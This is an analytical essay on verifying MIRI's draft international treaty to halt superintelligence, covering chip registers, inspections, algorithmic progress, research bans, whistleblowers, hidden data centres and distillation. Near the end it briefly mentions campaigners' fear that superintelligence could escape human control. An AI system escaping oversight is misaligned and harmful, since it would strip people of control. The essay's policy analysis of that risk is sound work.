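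Even TSMC's records are not a complete safeguard. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei Ascend processor and found a part made by TSMC, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Beijing may not know who owns them all, so it could submit an inaccurate register in good faith.

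According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Answering users' queries is less demanding than training, so this doesn't prove that China could train a frontier model on Ascend chips alone. But a company that served its customers with Huawei chips could use its Nvidia chips for other work.

China still has far less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's best chips are also less energy-efficient than Nvidia's, so a secret project that used them would need more electricity and be somewhat easier to find.

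This shortage would slow a Chinese attempt to build superintelligence, but it wouldn't prevent China from breaking MIRI's limits. If Colossus 2 had a million H100-equivalents, a site with 7% as many could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about ten hours.

The same is true of small errors in counting China's chips. If inspectors missed 1% of the 1.12 million chips that Epoch attributes to China without a named owner, and those 11,200 chips performed like H100s, they could exceed MIRI's limit in less than three days but would need about seven years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. An imperfect count could not prove full compliance, but it might be good enough to prevent the largest projects, provided that dangerous systems continue to need far more compute than MIRI's limit allows.

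The obvious remedy is to put inspectors in SMIC's factories, which are too large to hide and few enough to watch. MIRI's draft would require the factories to accept inspectors or stop production. China has good reason to resist because an inspector who counted working chips would learn how well SMIC was coping with American export controls. The United States could use that information to design further controls. Before letting inspectors in, China would probably want the United States either to promise not to do this or to end its controls on equipment.

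Inspectors would also be unable to count chips that left the factory before they arrived. They would need production records for those chips, which a determined government could falsify, and would have to check the records against purchases of memory, factory supplies and electricity. The longer governments wait to start inspections, the more chips China will have made without any outside count.

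### What inspectors would see

For each approved run, MIRI's draft gives the agreement's technical staff supervised access to all the training code and data. Inspectors could not take storage devices or data away, but the staff could ask for copies of the model during training and at the end. The staff would also have to share all the information they received with the American and Chinese governments. Taken literally, that requirement could give Beijing a copy of an American company's model, or Washington a copy of a Chinese one. The draft also includes a promise to protect commercial and state secrets, so negotiators would have to decide which rule took priority.

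A country may have to expose secrets to prove that it is complying, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency–security trade-off. They propose installing special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and sending its records to a separate data centre that both governments have inspected. Computers there could compare the records with what the operator had declared and, ideally, release only the result. An American inspector would then learn whether a Chinese training run had stayed within the limit without seeing the model or its data.

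The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also describes the aim as checking claims about AI without compromising security or trade secrets. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya of MIRI outlines a system of this kind that rival countries could add to existing data centres. The paper is still a working draft, and Cankaya asks specialists to point out its flaws.

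Military data centres are harder to check. MIRI's draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, and MIRI concedes that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring. But a full exemption would make the ban nearly meaningless. A military site with 10,000 H100s could exceed the limit in three days. To ensure that an exempt site could not do so within a year, negotiators would have to restrict it to about 79 H100s, which no major military is likely to accept.

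Rival armed forces have accepted inspectors before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's former missile plants, where they could weigh and scan vehicles but not enter the buildings. The START treaty went further and made both countries share flight data from missile tests.

Guards at the gate of a data centre could count the chips going in and out, and a meter outside could measure the power. Neither would show what the chips were computing. Inspectors could learn more by capping the connections between chips. To check the cap, they would need to examine the cables and network equipment but not the data. The host would still have to let them inside, and would worry that they might leave a listening device behind.

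I doubt either military would agree to this now. American law already lets the president refuse chemical weapons inspections on security grounds, and China has never accepted American inspections of its nuclear forces. The most plausible compromise is to keep military AI chips at a few declared sites, count them at the gate, and restrict their connections. Leaving the use of AI in weapons to another treaty would also help, since Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of work, governments could verify rules on such weapons only to a limited extent.

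## Checking research, better algorithms and hidden sites

Even if inspectors could count every AI chip, a limit on computing power would gradually stop working, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. An amount of compute that is too small to train a dangerous model one year could be enough a few years later. Researchers call these efficiency gains algorithmic progress, although much of the improvement comes from better training data.

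If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, after two years it will be a ninth of what it was. A forbidden result that once took 1,000 chips running for a month would then take the same chips about three days, or 111 chips a month. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a cluster of about that size fits in a 12-metre container, without cooling equipment that would look unusual from above.

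### How fast a compute limit decays

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered models from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a fall of 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on the averaging method. It forecasts about twentyfold over the following year.

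The table applies four of these rates to a run that now takes 1,000 chips a month.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time on 1,000 chips after two years | Chips for a month's run after two years | Years until 16 chips can do it in a month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.23-fold (lowest estimate, explained below) | 6 days | 200 | 5.2 |
| Threefold (Ho's 2024 paper) | 3 days | 111 | 3.8 |
| Tenfold (Ho's current guess) | 7 hours | 10 | 1.8 |
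| Twentyfold (MIRI) | Under 2 hours | 2 or 3 | 1.4 |

MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered. Ho currently guesses that a cluster of that size could do the forbidden work in less than two years. That is hardly longer than it might take to negotiate the treaty.

MIRI's estimate may be too high for this purpose. It measures how cheaply developers can match an ability that an earlier model already has, often with that model's help. Someone trying to build the first superintelligence would have no such model to copy.

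There is also some evidence that a limit on compute would slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that many of the measured gains came from using a few inventions at ever larger scale. In its experiments, the transformer, a modern design, was about six times as efficient as an older one in small training runs, but 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Ho calculates that this would explain a 2.23-fold improvement each year. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review that found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. If that remains true, a cap on training would also make new methods harder to find. But the experiments were tiny by current standards, and Ho points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

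Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues at MIRI cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute required about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. Another invention of that size could undermine a treaty with little warning.

Governments could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would then have to check many more people. To keep up with a threefold yearly fall in the computing power needed, MIRI's 16-chip registration limit would have to drop below two chips after two years. Eventually the limit would have to cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

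This is the main reason campaigners say time for a treaty is running out. Each year of delay also means more chips in the world and more time for governments to prepare secret sites. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, adds that a government that knew inspectors were coming in a year might build a hidden data centre before they arrived.

### MIRI's limits on research

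MIRI's draft would restrict research as well as chips. The research restrictions would cover training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper, methods for training across scattered sites, and advances in designing or making AI chips. More efficient chips matter because they are easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, this would cut the electricity needed for a given ability nearly fivefold a year.

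Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. The agreement's technical staff would sort restricted research into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and banned research, which nobody could fund, publish or teach.

Inspectors would check for restricted research mainly by keeping track of researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were doing similar work, monitor where they worked, and place auditors in the organisations hardest to judge. If each team held two interviews every working day, 23 teams could interview all 5,000 researchers twice a year. Covering the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences would take more than 300 teams.

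The technical staff could also check for forbidden research indirectly, by testing models that developers had trained with approval. If models trained with the same compute kept improving, somebody would probably still be doing the research. But these tests would not detect discoveries that a government used only in a secret project.

Scher calls the research ban one of the plan's weak points and is unsure whether the checks would work. An interviewer cannot make people reveal an idea they want to hide, and a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers with ordinary computers. Once AI systems do most of the research, inspectors would need to know what people were asking existing models to do, which is much harder to find out than where a few thousand people work. There are already signs of this shift. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex,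 a coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in spring 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

### The objection about free inquiry

Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, and hope to keep this ban narrow. That would be difficult, because a method that lets a hospital train a diagnostic model with a tenth of the data might work just as well for a general-purpose model. Officials who could change which research is banned might also do so for reasons unrelated to safety.

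A ban on AI research might not survive in American courts either. A 1946 law makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law violates free speech. If judges struck down the AI ban, the United States would be the country failing to comply, and China would have good reason to complain.

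Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin with milder measures aimed at funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with DNA. But they expected to resume most of their work under safety rules, whereas MIRI's ban might last for decades.

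Secrecy creates its own problems. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In the online discussion of the scenario, one participant wanted to confine advanced research to people with security clearances, with Chinese and American officials present in each other's laboratories. A reply warned that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was. Another participant pointed out a more serious problem. If someone found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would learn of it, and each could use it in secret. Publishing the method would be even worse, because everyone would have it.

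### Whistleblowers in a closed state

MIRI's draft forbids retaliation against people who report violations in good faith and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting. Member countries would also have to offer them and their families asylum and safe passage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no comparable protection for people who inform on their own governments.

These promises would be hard to rely on in China. An engineer who told foreign officials about a secret military data centre could be tried for espionage under a law that Beijing broadened in 2023. The draft would make such a prosecution a violation of the treaty, but China could veto any finding against itself. Asylum would help only if the engineer's family could also get out. An American who exposed a classified project would probably be prosecuted too, especially since the draft requires the technical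 staff to share everything they learn with Beijing.

The Soviet germ weapons programme gives a rough idea of how rarely insiders speak out. If it employed an average of 20,000 people during the roughly 15 years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected, it had one senior defector per 300,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a secret AI team of 200 would have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of a similar defection in any given year. If each member instead had a 1% yearly chance of reporting the project, the chance that at least one would report it in a given year would be 87%.

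The true figure for AI might be much higher than the Soviet one, because people who think their project could kill their own children have a strong reason to report it. Scher and colleagues expect governments to sign only once fear of AI is widespread. But a government that meant to cheat would try to recruit people who did not share that fear. MIRI seems too confident about China when it rates whistleblower programmes as very useful for checking on other countries, whatever the size of the hidden cluster.

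### Hidden chips and secret state projects

An intelligence agency can look for more than chips. Data centres need specialised cooling and electrical equipment, whose suppliers keep records, and large ones need heavy power lines. A state could bury the lines to hide them, but satellites could see the digging. Spies and intercepted messages may also reveal a project. Intelligence from member states helped nuclear inspectors learn of undeclared work in Iran and North Korea.

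A determined government could defeat many of these methods. It might put the chips in a former aluminium smelter, where heavy electricity use would be expected, or disguise them as a cryptocurrency mine, which also uses power steadily day and night. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce. Baker and colleagues say inspectors would struggle to find data centres that were underwater or otherwise hidden if their operators maintained good secrecy. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal, but they can't completely rule one out.

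In a summary of *AI 2040* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The remaining 1% would be about 200,000 frontier chips. They argue that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the monitored projects. That is reassuring in *AI 2040*, where the monitored projects continue to advance. Under MIRI's halt, they would stop advancing, and a slow secret project could eventually overtake them.

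Governments would combine several detection methods. If three independent checks each have a 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance that all three miss it is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. Ten such checks together would miss about one violation in 1,000.

Real checks are unlikely to be independent, because good concealment can defeat several of them at once. A government that can falsify its chip records can probably also coach the people whom inspectors interview. Suppose half of all cheating governments hide their projects well, and each check has only a 10% chance of catching them. The other half are careless, and each check has a 90% chance of catching them. Each check still catches half of all violations on average, but all three together miss about 36%. Even ten checks miss about 17%, nearly all of them by governments that hide well.

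Adding a check that fails for different reasons therefore helps more than adding another of the same kind. For example, a foreign company's sales records and a defector's testimony are a better combination than two sets of satellite pictures.

More sensitive checks would also raise more false alarms. If inspectors screened 10,000 ordinary buildings and wrongly suspected 1% of them, they would have 100 innocent sites to investigate, five times MIRI's yearly limit on challenge inspections in one country. Searching more sites would also expose more secrets. An article in War on the Rocks argues that these problems make each other worse, because limits on what inspectors see leave doubts, which opponents of the treaty can use to demand even more intrusive checks.

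### Models that are already public

No treaty can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. DeepSeek and OpenAI have both released models above MIRI's proposed limit, and a government that cheated could start from the best model available for download. That model is only about three months behind the best proprietary ones by Sebastian Raschka's measure. A treaty could still prevent the release of better models, and the sooner it did, the weaker a cheating government's starting model would be.

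Distillation spreads abilities even when companies keep their parameters secret. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the model it was trained to imitate, using about 3% of the training compute. At the threefold yearly rate, algorithmic progress would take more than three years to produce the same saving. Developers usually count only the compute used for the new model, so negotiators would need to decide whether the compute used to train the original model also counts towards a treaty's limit.

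The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. According to Reuters, in talks in July Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

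China's defence of the technique is reasonable, but it does not address the complaint that Chinese companies broke their suppliers' rules. The accusations suggest that these companies will take what they can get from American models, but they are much weaker evidence that Beijing would break a treaty it had signed. Leahy and Alfour put much of the blame on American companies, which sell public access to their best systems and publish key techniques. Washington could restrict both without China's consent.

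Distillation threatens an American lead more than it threatens a halt. It helps weaker developers catch up with stronger ones, but does little to help anyone surpass the best existing model. If all frontier training stopped, distillation could make today's abilities cheaper and more widespread, but it would not lead directly to superintelligence.

### How much certainty is enough

How reliable verification must be depends heavily on the breakout time. The table assumes that governments need three months to respond. It compares a project that inspectors have a 10% chance of finding each month with a better-hidden one that they have a 2% chance of finding.

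| Breakout time | Found in time at 10% a month | Found in time at 2% a month |
|---|---:|---:|
| 6 months | 27% | 6% |
| 1 year | 61% | 17% |
| 2 years | 89% | 35% |
| 5 years | 99.8% | 68% |

With a long breakout time, even fairly poor inspectors would probably find the project in time. But better algorithms shorten the breakout time. If compute were the only obstacle and the amount needed fell threefold a year, a project that would take two years today would take eight months if it started a year from now, and less than three months if it started a year after that. MIRI's research ban is meant to prevent this, so the treaty depends heavily on the ban even though it is hard to check.

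A treaty can deter a government from cheating without guaranteeing that nobody succeeds. In the earlier payoff example, a government that saw a 5% risk of losing control valued racing against a restrained rival at 45. If it had a 90% chance of being caught, a penalty above about 5 would make its expected payoff from cheating negative. At a 50% chance, the penalty would have to exceed 45.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would have less than a 10% chance of winning in its scenario, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. One reader objected that China would gain anyway because the agreement would slow the United States, but China would get that benefit just by signing. Cheating would add only a small chance of winning, and the United States might restart its own work if it found out.

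Deterrence alone is not enough for campaigners who expect superintelligence to escape control. To them, a 10% chance that a secret project succeeds is close to a 10% chance of human extinction, and a government might cheat because it underestimated the danger or its chance of being caught by inspectors.

Governments could reduce that chance by lengthening the breakout time. Scher and colleagues say that if countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They decided against recommending this because it would end the safe uses of today's AI, and because they are optimistic that inspectors could keep track of the chips. Governments that trusted each other's inspectors less would have to keep fewer chips.
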